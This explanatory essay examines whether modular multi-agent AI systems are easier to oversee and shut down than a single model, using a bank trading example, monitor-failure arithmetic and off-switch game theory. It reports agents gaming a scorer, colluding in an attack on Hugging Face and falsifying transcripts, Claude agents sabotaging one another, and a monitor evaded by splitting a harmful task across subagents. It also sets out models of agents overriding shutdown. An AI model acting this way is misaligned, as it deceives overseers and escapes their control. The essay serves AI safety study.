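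A single model's written reasoning can help an overseer a great deal. Xu and Gao had GPT-4.1 look for errors in the runs of an agent that played text games. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 58.8 per cent of runs when it could read the agent's reasoning, and in only about 15 per cent when it could not. But written reasoning may be unfaithful, which means that it does not reflect how the model actually reached its answer. Dividing the work does not remove this problem, because D's explanation of its analysis can be unfaithful too.

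Division does improve the record of what passes between stages. Within a single model, information can move between stages through the model's internal numbers as well as its text, so the table it wrote out may not be all that influenced its analysis. If C and D run separately and the wrapper controls the only channel between them, the log contains everything D received from C, though the overseer may not understand it all. The claim that a multi-agent system is easier to govern than a single AGI depends heavily on having this complete record.

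She can also use the record for an experiment by correcting the table that C sent, running D again and seeing whether the conclusion changes. When Chen and colleagues let a judge rerun systems to test its suspicions, the judge's accuracy on the step rose from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent, a small but useful gain. With a single model, the bank could get the same clean test by starting a new session that contained only the corrected table, but that would also divide the work.

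Dividing the work helps overseers most when modules have few channels and exchange small messages that someone can check against an outside source, such as a filing. It helps less if C and D send each other long passages of free text or share a memory that the wrapper does not record. If the bank replaced D with twenty agents that debated the company's prospects in English, it would have to store hundreds more messages but would still have only one filing to check them against.

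## Do safe modules make a safe whole?

The bank could test each of its modules, find every one safe, and still have an unsafe system. Suppose it wants to keep its holding in any one company below $10 million. Its engineers prove that D respects the limit, because D keeps a running total of what it has bought and refuses any purchase that would break the limit. A year later the bank adds a second trading module, F, with the same rule and the same proof. D and F can now each buy almost $10 million of shares in the same company, which would put the bank over its limit. The proof for D kept the bank within the limit only while D was the only buyer.

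### Guarantees that depend on other modules

Engineers handle such dependencies with assume-guarantee reasoning. The method comes from formal verification, the branch of computing that proves mathematically what a program will do. A claim about a module M takes the form

⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩

which means that M guarantees G as long as its surroundings satisfy the assumption A. To show that the whole system has the property G, engineers must also prove that the other modules satisfy A:

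If ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨G⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨G⟩

Here ∥ means that the two run together, and "true" means that the claim needs no assumption. In the bank's case, M₁ is D, G is the limit, M₂ is everything else connected to the trading account, and A is the condition that nothing else buys shares. F makes A false, so the limit is no longer guaranteed.

The method makes large proofs manageable. If ten modules can each be in 100 states, the whole system can be in 100¹⁰ combinations, far too many to examine. Checking the modules one at a time involves about 1,000 states, plus those needed to represent the assumptions. The bank can also replace a module without repeating every proof, as long as the new one gives the same guarantee under the same assumption.

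Modules often depend on each other. D stays within its limit if the bank's ledger module reports the holding correctly, and the ledger reports it correctly if D records every purchase. Using each claim to prove the other would be circular. The argument is sound if the ledger starts with the right figure and each module's correct behaviour at one step depends only on the other's correct behaviour at earlier steps.

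All this suits D's limit because ordinary code enforces it. Nobody can yet prove that a language model such as the one in C will read every filing correctly. The assumption for B is hard even to state in a useful form, because only trials can show which hidden instructions on web pages B would obey. For B and C, the bank has test results instead of proofs. Test results also depend on the assumption that real inputs will resemble the test inputs, which another module can break just by writing in a different style.

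Later modules may not detect when an assumption fails. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline whose later stages gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had found any substantial evidence. This is a single case, but the mistake is easy to build into a system because it can happen even when each stage follows its instructions exactly.

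The wrapper can enforce some assumptions. If its gateway totals the trading account's holdings and refuses any order that would break the limit, the account stays within the limit no matter how many trading modules the bank adds. The proof then depends on the gateway working correctly and on every order passing through it.

Some kinds of safety cannot be divided among modules in this way. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group had Claude break the operation into subtasks that looked harmless, then gave these to other copies of Claude. Only the overall plan was harmful, so a monitor that judged each agent's work separately had little to find.

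### Complex and tightly coupled systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a more pessimistic argument in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He thought serious accidents were inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that one event follows another quickly, with little slack and few chances to intervene. In a system with both, small failures will sooner or later combine faster than anyone can understand them. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the structure of the system, not because they are frequent.

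His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They misjudged the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling.

Something similar could happen in the bank's system even if every module is well made. Suppose the exchange is slow to respond, so D sends an order again. The wrapper detects a sudden rise in orders and slows every module, as its rules require. The slowdown delays another module that was about to sell a futures contract to offset the risk of D's purchase, and the price falls in the meantime. Resending an order and slowing the modules are both sensible, but together they cause a loss. Perrow warned that safety devices can cause accidents in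 this way, because each one adds interactions.

Perrow also saw a conflict over who should be in control. Unexpected interactions require people close to the problem who are free to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires a central authority and immediate obedience to rehearsed procedures. He doubted that an organisation could do both. A wrapper is a form of centralised control. It can react to a familiar fault in a fraction of a second, but it has no rule for an interaction that nobody foresaw.

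The usual reply is that designers can loosen the coupling and remove channels. If 20 modules can all contact one another directly, they have

20 × 19 / 2 = 190

channels between them, whereas if each can contact only the wrapper, they have 20. The bank could also hold D's orders for a minute before sending them, which would give other checks time to finish. And it could let each module work from its own copy of the data, so that a corrupted file affects only one of them.

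This is good advice, but counting channels exaggerates the benefit. If the wrapper delivers whatever it receives, text from B can still influence all 19 other modules, so the wrapper has to restrict who may send what to whom. Modules can also affect one another without sending messages, as the copies of Claude did in the Bun port when they worked on shared files. D and F would interact through the share price even with no channel between them, because each one's purchases raise the price the other pays.

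Loose coupling can also make a system too slow for its purpose. A minute's delay hardly matters to a bank that holds shares for months, but it would ruin a business that trades on price movements lasting a few seconds. Perrow did not think redesign could make every technology safe, and he recommended abandoning nuclear power. His theory is hard to test because there is no agreed measure of complexity or coupling, and it is easy to find some of each after an accident. It is more useful as a list of things to reduce than as a prediction that a particular system will fail.

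### When monitors miss the same fault

Designers often respond to unreliable parts by adding more checks. Suppose three monitors watch D's orders, and each misses 10 per cent of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same fault only 0.1 per cent of the time, since 0.1³ = 0.001. Now suppose that a fifth of each monitor's misses have one shared cause, such as a type of fraud that was absent from the data used to train all three. That cause alone makes all of them miss 2 per cent of faults. Each monitor's other misses, 8 per cent of faults, are still independent, so the total is roughly

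0.2 × 0.1 + 0.08³ ≈ 0.0205

Out of 10,000 faults, about 205 would get past all three monitors instead of 10. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. For n monitors that each miss a share q of faults, where a fraction β of the misses has a shared cause, the formula is

P(all miss) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

| Number of monitors | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a fifth of misses share a cause |
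|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% |

The second monitor is well worth adding in either case. After the third, more monitors of the same kind achieve almost nothing, because the figure cannot fall below 2 per cent however many are added. Reducing the shared fraction from a fifth to a tenth would lower the figure for three monitors to about 1.1 per cent.

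The bank can estimate the shared fraction by planting faults. Out of 1,000 planted faults, it should expect about one to escape all three monitors if the monitors are independent, and about 20 if they share a fifth of their misses. But the test covers only the faults people think to plant, and those people may overlook the same things as the people who built the monitors.

Such a test becomes impractical when failures must be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently when lives depend on them. If two programs are supposed to fail together only once in a billion runs, an engineer would need billions of runs to check this.

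### Programs written separately

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). At the time, many engineers favoured N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system accepts the majority's answer. Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not to discuss the work with one another. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 randomly chosen tests.

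Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million further tests and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the others each succeeded on more than 99 per cent of the tests. But on some tests as many as eight failed together. If the programs had failed independently, the chance of eight failing together on any of the million tests would have been only about one in 5,000, even if every program had failed on 1 per cent of them.

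The joint failures probably happened because some parts of the problem were harder than others. When Knight and Leveson asked the students what had given them most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Programmers can make the same mistakes even when they are kept apart and can't copy each other. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how the software was developed would have done little to reduce the faults that caused the joint failures.

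Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, which used students and only one problem. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some of these critics had described it inaccurately. They had rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, but they limited their conclusion to the problem they tested, in a passage that the engineer Jack Ganssle quotes. They concluded that people should use the technique with care and allow for shared errors when calculating its reliability, not that a second program is worthless.

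Two systems that Knight and Leveson describe used it cautiously. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed for too long, since the crew had backup procedures. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red if its two programs gave different results. Neither system had to decide which program was right. The bank's wrapper could similarly hold an order whenever two monitors disagreed. This is safer than taking a vote, but it doesn't catch a mistake that both monitors make.

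### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with N-version programming again. Language models could also be used as multiple monitors, but how much this helps depends on whether the monitors make different mistakes.

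Language models' errors differ less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42 per cent of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13 per cent at random.

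Models from the same company agreed more often, but after adjusting for accuracy the difference was only 2 percentage points in the first collection and 7 in the second. Better models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A bank that buys its monitor from a rival of D's supplier therefore gains some independence, but probably not much, and it may lose some of that if it insists on each company's best model.

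These percentages measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They are not values of β and don't directly measure how often both fail. Part of the agreement may also come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. Still, a monitor faces a similar problem when D's reasoning is plausible but mistaken. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

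Voting does not necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so the vote failed to select an available correct answer on about 14 per cent. A check against an outside source, such as the text of the law or the company's filing, would be more independent than another model's answer.

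### How errors spread through a team

The arrangement of the modules affects how many errors there are for monitors to catch. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts failures in teams of language-model agents into 14 types. In the April 2025 version of the study, about 42 per cent of failures came from the specification and design of the system, 37 per cent from agents working at cross purposes, and 21 per cent from not checking the result properly. Adding an agent to verify the work helped but did not solve the problem.

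The final version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* covers more than 1,600 runs from seven agent frameworks. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now several generations old, so the proportion of each type of failure may have changed. The types themselves are likely to last longer, because a better model can still follow a bad specification and two good agents can still misunderstand each other.

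Checking each piece of a divided job matters more in a large team. Suppose 20 modules each do one piece, each makes an error 2 per cent of the time, and any error spoils the result. Without checks, the result is wrong

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 per cent

of the time. If an orchestrator catches three quarters of the errors before they spread, the figure falls to 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses a model of this kind, which assumes that the modules' errors are independent and that the orchestrator catches a constant share of them.

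Correlation has a different effect here than it does on monitors. If all 20 modules tended to fail on the same jobs, fewer jobs would contain an error. But in those jobs almost everything would be wrong, and comparing one module's work with another's would reveal very little.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They used models from three companies and gave every arrangement the same tools, prompts and total amount of text to reason with. The error factor in the table compares the errors in a team's recorded working with those in a single agent's.

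| Arrangement | How the agents work together | Error factor | Coordination failures | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | – | 1.0 | – | 46.6% |
| Independent | Separately, with results combined at the end | 17.2 | 0% | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | By discussing the work directly | 7.8 | 3.2% | 47.7% |
| Centralised | Through an orchestrator | 4.4 | 1.8% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | Through an orchestrator and directly | 5.1 | 12.4% | 45.2% |

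A single agent failed on 53 per cent of the tasks and the independent team on 63 per cent, so the factor of 17.2 does not mean that the team failed 17 times as often. When Kim, Gu and colleagues controlled for other measures of coordination, the error factor was no longer a statistically significant predictor of success. The comparison supports having an orchestrator check the work before combining it, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

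The column for coordination failures is more relevant to Perrow's argument. In these failures, agents misread messages, clashed over who should do what or lost track of the state of the work. They were about seven times as common in the hybrid team as in the centralised one. Both teams had an orchestrator, but the hybrid team also let agents contact one another directly. This is some evidence for having fewer communication channels, although the independent agents, which had none, completed the fewest tasks.

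The kind of task mattered most. A centralised team did 81 per cent better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents could research news, filings and operations separately. All four kinds of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent at a planning game in which each step depended on the one before. The bank's financial reports are therefore well suited to division, and success on them would be weak evidence that modules that have to plan together would also succeed. None of these tests measured whether the teams did anything they were not supposed to do, so the results don't show whether the teams completed their tasks safely.

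### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the best-documented example of agents combining in a way nobody intended. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the attack from the agents' messages and detailed records of about 1,300 agent runs.

OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on tasks that measure whether an AI can exploit weaknesses in software. It intended each agent to work alone. By mistake, some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered other agents in the same position and set up a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, they mainly wanted to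 learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could deceive it.

OpenAI had not given these agents an orchestrator, but one agent took on that role. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents that METR chose at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with this one. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents. Others ran such experiments under pressure from agents assigned to recruit volunteers.

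More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the research would be useful to everyone and because they were inclined to help their peers. At least one agent, quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong page *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, called the attack malicious and decided to stay out of it.

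The case shows several of the weaknesses described above. Any test of a single agent rested on the false assumption that it would be alone. The agents' failures also had a common cause, since many of the agents faced the same kind of impossible task and expected the same scorer to judge them. Once the attack began to succeed, hundreds of agents switched to it within hours.

The incident is weaker evidence about narrow modules inside a wrapper, because all these agents were general enough to write software and plan an attack. A chess engine with access to the message board could not have contributed. Anderson notes that OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks, so the incident does not show what would have happened in a well-supervised system.

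The investigation also had limits. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI systems it describes as often unreliable. A small share of the agents' activity was missing from the records, and the agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. OpenAI defined the scope and could remove non-public information, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what METR notes in the report. The main facts are unlikely to be wrong, because they are based on a very large number of messages. The account of why the agents joined is less certain, because it relies on their written reasoning.

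### Agents that follow, and agents that fight

Anderson draws four lessons from this attack and other recent incidents. Safe agents do not necessarily form a safe group. Failures may spread through many agents at once. Groups that escape control may tend to adopt ambitious goals. And developers will find it hard to train agents that cooperate without also colluding or fighting.

Anderson suggests that a failure could spread between agents through messages, or reach many at once through a trigger in a shared environment, such as a web page that thousands of them read. The bank's wrapper could filter messages between modules, but this would not help if B and D read the same poisoned page. He therefore recommends that monitors be different models from the agents they watch, preferably from a different family. The evidence on shared errors suggests that using different models is worthwhile but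 will not make the monitors independent.

Anderson also reports that OpenAI attributes part of the incident to training agents to work as subagents of an orchestrator, which made them more likely to defer to other agents. This complicates modular designs, whose modules need to accept assignments. D should accept assignments from A, but not from an unknown agent that words its requests the same way. The bank can rely less on D to tell them apart by having the wrapper deliver assignments only from A.

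Agents that refuse to give way can be just as troublesome. Anderson describes an experiment from Anthropic's 2026 work *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, in which several Claude agents shared a codebase. Each was told to convert it into a particular programming language, but they were not all given the same language. The agents tried to stop one another and sometimes escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware. Converting code is harmless, and each agent might have done it safely in its own project. The danger came from giving agents incompatible instructions for the same code, a mistake that a bank with several departments could easily make.

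Another result from the same work suggests that groups are not always more capable. Anthropic compared a coordinated group of agents with separate agents that each searched one section of code, and the two approaches found similar numbers of security weaknesses for the same amount of computing. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where speed is important and agents can use each other's discoveries to decide where to look.

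### Can a group have an aim that none of its members has?

Tomašev and colleagues think it may. They cite the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that a group such as a company can have beliefs and motives distinct from those of its members. This can happen through voting. Suppose the bank's system buys a share if the price is low, the debt is manageable and the accounts are reliable. Three modules judge each point, and the majority decides.

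| | Low price? | Manageable debt? | Reliable accounts? | Should the bank buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Module 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Module 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority on each point | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The system buys the share, although every module would have voted against the purchase if the bank had put that question to them directly. No module is faulty, and the result comes entirely from the rule for combining their answers.

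A single odd decision does not show that a system has an aim, however. The system would need to reach the same result by different routes, for example by finding a new one when someone blocks the old one. One would also have to rule out the simpler explanation that the members themselves want the result.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face pass the first test fairly well, since they eventually set up another message board after OpenAI cleared the original without noticing what it was. They fail the second because most of them already had the group's aim, since deceiving the scorer would have helped each agent that was stuck on an impossible task. The agents that gave up their own chances to help the rest come closer to what List and Pettit describe, because the group's success had replaced their assigned task, but they too had adopted the group's aim.

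Anderson argues that selection could change a group's aims over time. Agents with ambitious goals are more likely to need help, so they have more reason to recruit others. If operators or chance events keep breaking groups up, the persistent and well-hidden ones will remain. He admits that the evidence from Hugging Face is mixed, because the group kept to a modest goal, passing a test. His account of recruitment also starts with an agent that already has an ambitious goal.

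Selecting among modules can still give the whole system something like an aim that none of them has. Suppose the bank uses five parsing modules and its orchestrator sends each filing to whichever has recently been fastest. Modules that flag doubtful figures take longer, so they receive less work. After a few months, almost every filing goes to a module that rarely flags any. If the bank removes that module, the work moves to another that rarely flags figures. The system behaves as if it were trying to keep warnings from the overseer, although the modules only read filings and the orchestrator only chooses the fastest module.

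Inspecting the modules one by one would not reveal this, because none of them has changed. The bank would have to notice that the number of warnings had fallen while the filings had become no easier to read. It could then fix the problem by changing the rule that assigns the work, without changing the parsers.

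## Do modules that accept shutdown form a system that accepts it?

Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it is disposed to let people correct it or switch it off. A recent result in game theory shows that two agents can each be corrigible alone and still have reason to override the off switch when they work side by side. So if the bank tests its two trading modules, D and F, and finds that each one stops when told to, it can't conclude that the pair will stop too. The explanation starts with a single agent, where the problem is already hard.

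### The shutdown problem

A chess engine is easy to switch off because it has no information about its switch and no way to reach it. Thornley (2024) makes this point about MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, in *The shutdown problem*. An agent that knows about its switch and can interfere with it is harder to switch off, because it can achieve most goals better if it keeps running. Even without a survival instinct, an agent whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its switch, since it cannot fetch coffee once it is off.

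In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) looked for a utility function that would remove this incentive. They wanted the agent to shut down when someone pressed the button, but to have no incentive to prevent or cause the press. They also wanted it to create other agents only if those agents obeyed shutdown commands, and otherwise to do its ordinary job well.

Simply rewarding the agent for shutting down does not work. Suppose D expects 10 points from its job, and its designers award it 2 points for shutting down when someone presses the button. D then gains by keeping people away from the button. If they award it 50 points, D gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Only an award equal to what D expects from carrying on removes both incentives, and that amount changes whenever D's prospects change.

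Soares and colleagues therefore examined a technique called utility indifference, which adjusts the award automatically. Let U_N be the utility function for the ordinary job and U_S the one that rewards a proper shutdown. If someone presses the button, the agent receives

U_S + E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed]

where E stands for the expected value. On average the two U_S terms cancel, so the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. It will pay nothing to make a press more or less likely. After a press it still shuts down, because shutting down gives the highest value of U_S.

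The cancellation can also give the agent a reason to arrange its own shutdown after bad luck. Suppose the agent will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the formula values this plan at 10. The agent therefore prefers to build the arm, as if being shut down after tails could prevent tails.

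### Agents that build other agents

The same cancellation defeats the requirement about creating other agents, which is especially important in a modular system. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is starting a construction project and must write the software for the heavy machinery. It could make the machines stop when someone presses the button, but this would take a little extra time. The numbers below are illustrative.

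| | Machines that obey the button | Machines that ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nobody presses | 99.9 | 100 |
| U_S if somebody presses | 10 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 89.9 | 1,100 |
| Total if somebody presses | 99.9 | 100 |

The agent chooses the machines that ignore the button because doing so gains it a tenth of a point. A larger penalty would not change this choice, because the correction would grow by the same amount. Telling the agent to put preserving the button above everything else is no better, since it might then use enormous resources to check repeatedly that people could still shut it down.

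An orchestrator is in the same position as this agent whenever it starts a new module or writes software for one. The bank can reduce the danger by letting only the wrapper start processes and grant permissions, so that every new module has a stop control whatever the orchestrator's goals. Any module that can rent a computer elsewhere would escape this rule.

Later work often treats the requirement about other agents separately. Thornley's definition of a shutdownable agent leaves it out. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) first seeks a guarantee for an agent that makes a single decision. Only its later analysis of longer sequences of decisions covers other agents that the agent might create. A proof that a module will accept shutdown may therefore not cover the work it has handed to other agents.

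Thornley also proved three theorems that apply more widely than the earlier results. Roughly, an agent that has a preference about whether the button is pressed will try to bring about the outcome it prefers. Agents that discriminate finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have such a preference. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later. Patience is useful in an agent that manages a long project, so making the agent more useful can make it harder to shut down.

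Each of these theorems depends on conditions, so they do not prove that the problem is insoluble. To be sure that an agent will leave the button alone, a designer has to make the agent violate at least one of the conditions. When Thornley first examined them, he found none that a useful agent could clearly violate in a way that would clearly help.

This favours modules that are narrow in ability. A module that cannot represent its own shutdown has no preference about it, so the theorems do not apply to that module. Modules built from general language models lack this protection, because those models were trained on a great deal of text about off switches.

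### Waiting for a person's decision

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes making the agent uncertain about what people want. In the game, the agent is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the person; announce the action and wait for the person to approve it or switch the agent off; or switch itself off. The agent aims to do what is best for the person but does not know exactly how good the action would be.

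Suppose D can make a trade that it estimates has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the bank and a 20 per cent chance of costing it 20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the overseer knows whether the trade would make money and always decides correctly, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, because she blocks the trade whenever it would lose money. D does better by waiting, even though it estimates that the trade is probably good.

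Waiting is less attractive if the person makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car can be fairly sure what it ought to do, and it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. They model a person's mistakes by supposing that she approves an action worth u with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−u/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 1, she approves an action worth 1 about 73 per cent of the time. With β = 0.4, she does so about 92 per cent of the time.

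Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out exactly where the agent stops waiting if its beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It prefers to wait, or is indifferent, when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

Above the upper limit it acts without asking, and below the lower limit it switches itself off. If σ and β are both 1, the limit is 0.5. If σ falls to 0.5, the limit falls to 0.125. A specialist module that gets better at predicting the results of its work becomes less uncertain, so it can lose its reason to consult the overseer unless she improves too.

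In a version of the off-switch game by Garber and colleagues, cited in *The Oversight Game* (2025), private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown. For example, D may have seen a price that the overseer has not, and treat her refusal as a sign of ignorance. The bank deliberately restricts what each module can see, and each restriction makes it more likely that a module or the overseer will decide without information held elsewhere in the system.

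### Two agents and one off switch

Agrawal and colleagues extended the game to several agents with one human overseer. The agents simultaneously choose whether to act, wait or switch off. The actual payoff is the same for everyone, but the agents can have different beliefs about it. An agent is individually corrigible if it would be willing to wait when all the others are off.

They define corrigibility for a group using a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium, and if in every equilibrium each agent finds waiting at least as good as its other options. They consider only equilibria in which no agent chooses at random. Under this definition a group also fails if one of its members would rather switch itself off than wait, so some failures are inconvenient but not dangerous.

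They found that corrigibility carries over from the agents to the group if payoffs are additive. This means that the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values, u₁ + u₂. Suppose agent 2 acts. Agent 1 then compares

- acting: E[u₁] + E[u₂]
- waiting: W₁ + E[u₂]
- switching off: E[u₂]

where W₁ is what waiting would be worth to agent 1 if it were alone. The same E[u₂] appears in all three lines, so it makes no difference to the choice. The argument also works if agent 2 waits, because the person's decision about the pair then splits into two separate decisions, and it extends to any number of agents. An earlier paper, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), had shown that designers could make agents corrigible in particular cases by giving them suitable beliefs about the game and about the person's rationality.

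### Two advertising campaigns

Agrawal and colleagues show that the result can fail when payoffs are not additive. In their example, a company is considering two advertising campaigns. Agent 1 controls campaign 1, agent 2 controls campaign 2, and a marketing manager oversees both. Each agent can launch its campaign without permission, ask the manager, or scrap the campaign for good.

If only one campaign runs, the company gets that campaign's value, u₁ or u₂. If both run, they share one budget, with 40 per cent for campaign 1 and 60 per cent for campaign 2, so the value is

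0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂

Each agent is optimistic about its own campaign and pessimistic about the other. It gives its own a mean value of 0.48 and the other a mean of −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The manager knows the true values but makes mistakes, with β = 1.

Each agent would ask the manager if it were alone, because 0.48 is just below the limit of 0.5. The table gives the agents' expected payoffs when both are present, with agent 1's first in each cell.

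| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

The figures in the top left cell come directly from the agents' beliefs. If both campaigns run, agent 1 expects 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.6 × (−0.48) = −0.096, and agent 2 expects 0.4 × (−0.48) + 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.096. The figures in cells where an agent waits also account for the manager's possible mistakes.

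Suppose both agents plan to wait. Agent 1 expects 0.39 if it waits and 0.41 if it launches its campaign, so it launches. Agent 2 now expects 0.03 if it waits and 0.10 if it launches, so it launches too. Agent 1 has no reason to go back to waiting, which would now give it −0.18 instead of −0.10. Both agents therefore override the manager, and this is the only equilibrium among the nine cells.

Agent 1 overrides her because she might run only campaign 2, which it expects to lose money, and launching campaign 1 rules that out. Agent 2 overrides her because she might run only campaign 1, which it expects to lose money. Yet by their own estimates, both would have done better if both had waited. Agent 1's expected payoff would have been 0.39 instead of −0.10, and agent 2's would have been 0.40 instead of 0.10.

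Agrawal and colleagues also give a rule that explains the result without the table. If agent 2 acts, agent 1 should consider only what its own action adds:

z = (0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂ = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂

Agent 1 will wait only if z meets the condition for a single agent. The mean of z is 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.384, and its variance is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, so the limit is 0.32 / 2 = 0.16. The mean is well above the limit, so agent 1 acts. The same calculation for agent 2 gives a mean of 0.576 and a limit of 0.36, so it also acts.

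Sharing the budget reduced the average value of agent 1's action slightly, from 0.48 to 0.384. But it cut the variance from 1 to 0.32, so the agent had much less to learn from the manager's decision. The harm from her mistakes then outweighed the benefit of her knowledge.

A single agent in charge of both campaigns would have behaved better. With agent 1's beliefs, it would scrap campaign 2 and ask the manager about campaign 1, because that cell gives it the most of the nine, 0.49. With agent 2's beliefs, it would scrap campaign 1 and ask about campaign 2. In this example, the two agents bypass the manager because control is divided between them.

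Both agents act without permission partly because they disagree about which campaign is better. When the other agent acts, agent 1 overrides the manager only if it thinks its own campaign is better by more than 0.4, and agent 2 only if it thinks its own is better by more than 0.6. If they shared the same beliefs, these conditions could not both hold, so at most one agent would act without permission. Designers could easily create the disagreement by accident, for instance by training each module on data about its own campaign's successes.

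### How much depends on the assumptions

The example has only two agents, which choose without communicating or seeing each other's choices. Agrawal and colleagues say that changing these assumptions could make the problem better or worse, and the table supports this. Suppose agent 1 chooses first and agent 2 sees its choice. If agent 1 waits, agent 2 will wait too, because waiting gives it 0.40 and acting gives it 0.39. If agent 1 acts, agent 2 will act. Agent 1 therefore does best by waiting, and the manager keeps control. But if agent 2 chooses first, agent 1 will act whatever agent 2 does, so agent 2 acts as well.

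An orchestrator that collected the modules' decisions in the right order could therefore prevent the override. But the first order works only because agent 2's payoffs differ by about 0.01, and a small change in its beliefs could reverse that difference.

The manager in the example is also unusually unreliable. More than a quarter of the time, she would reject an action worth 1, even though she knows the true values. If β were below about 0.42, neither agent would gain by answering the other's override with one of its own. Giving the overseer better information and more time could therefore make the modules more willing to consult her, provided they know her decisions have improved.

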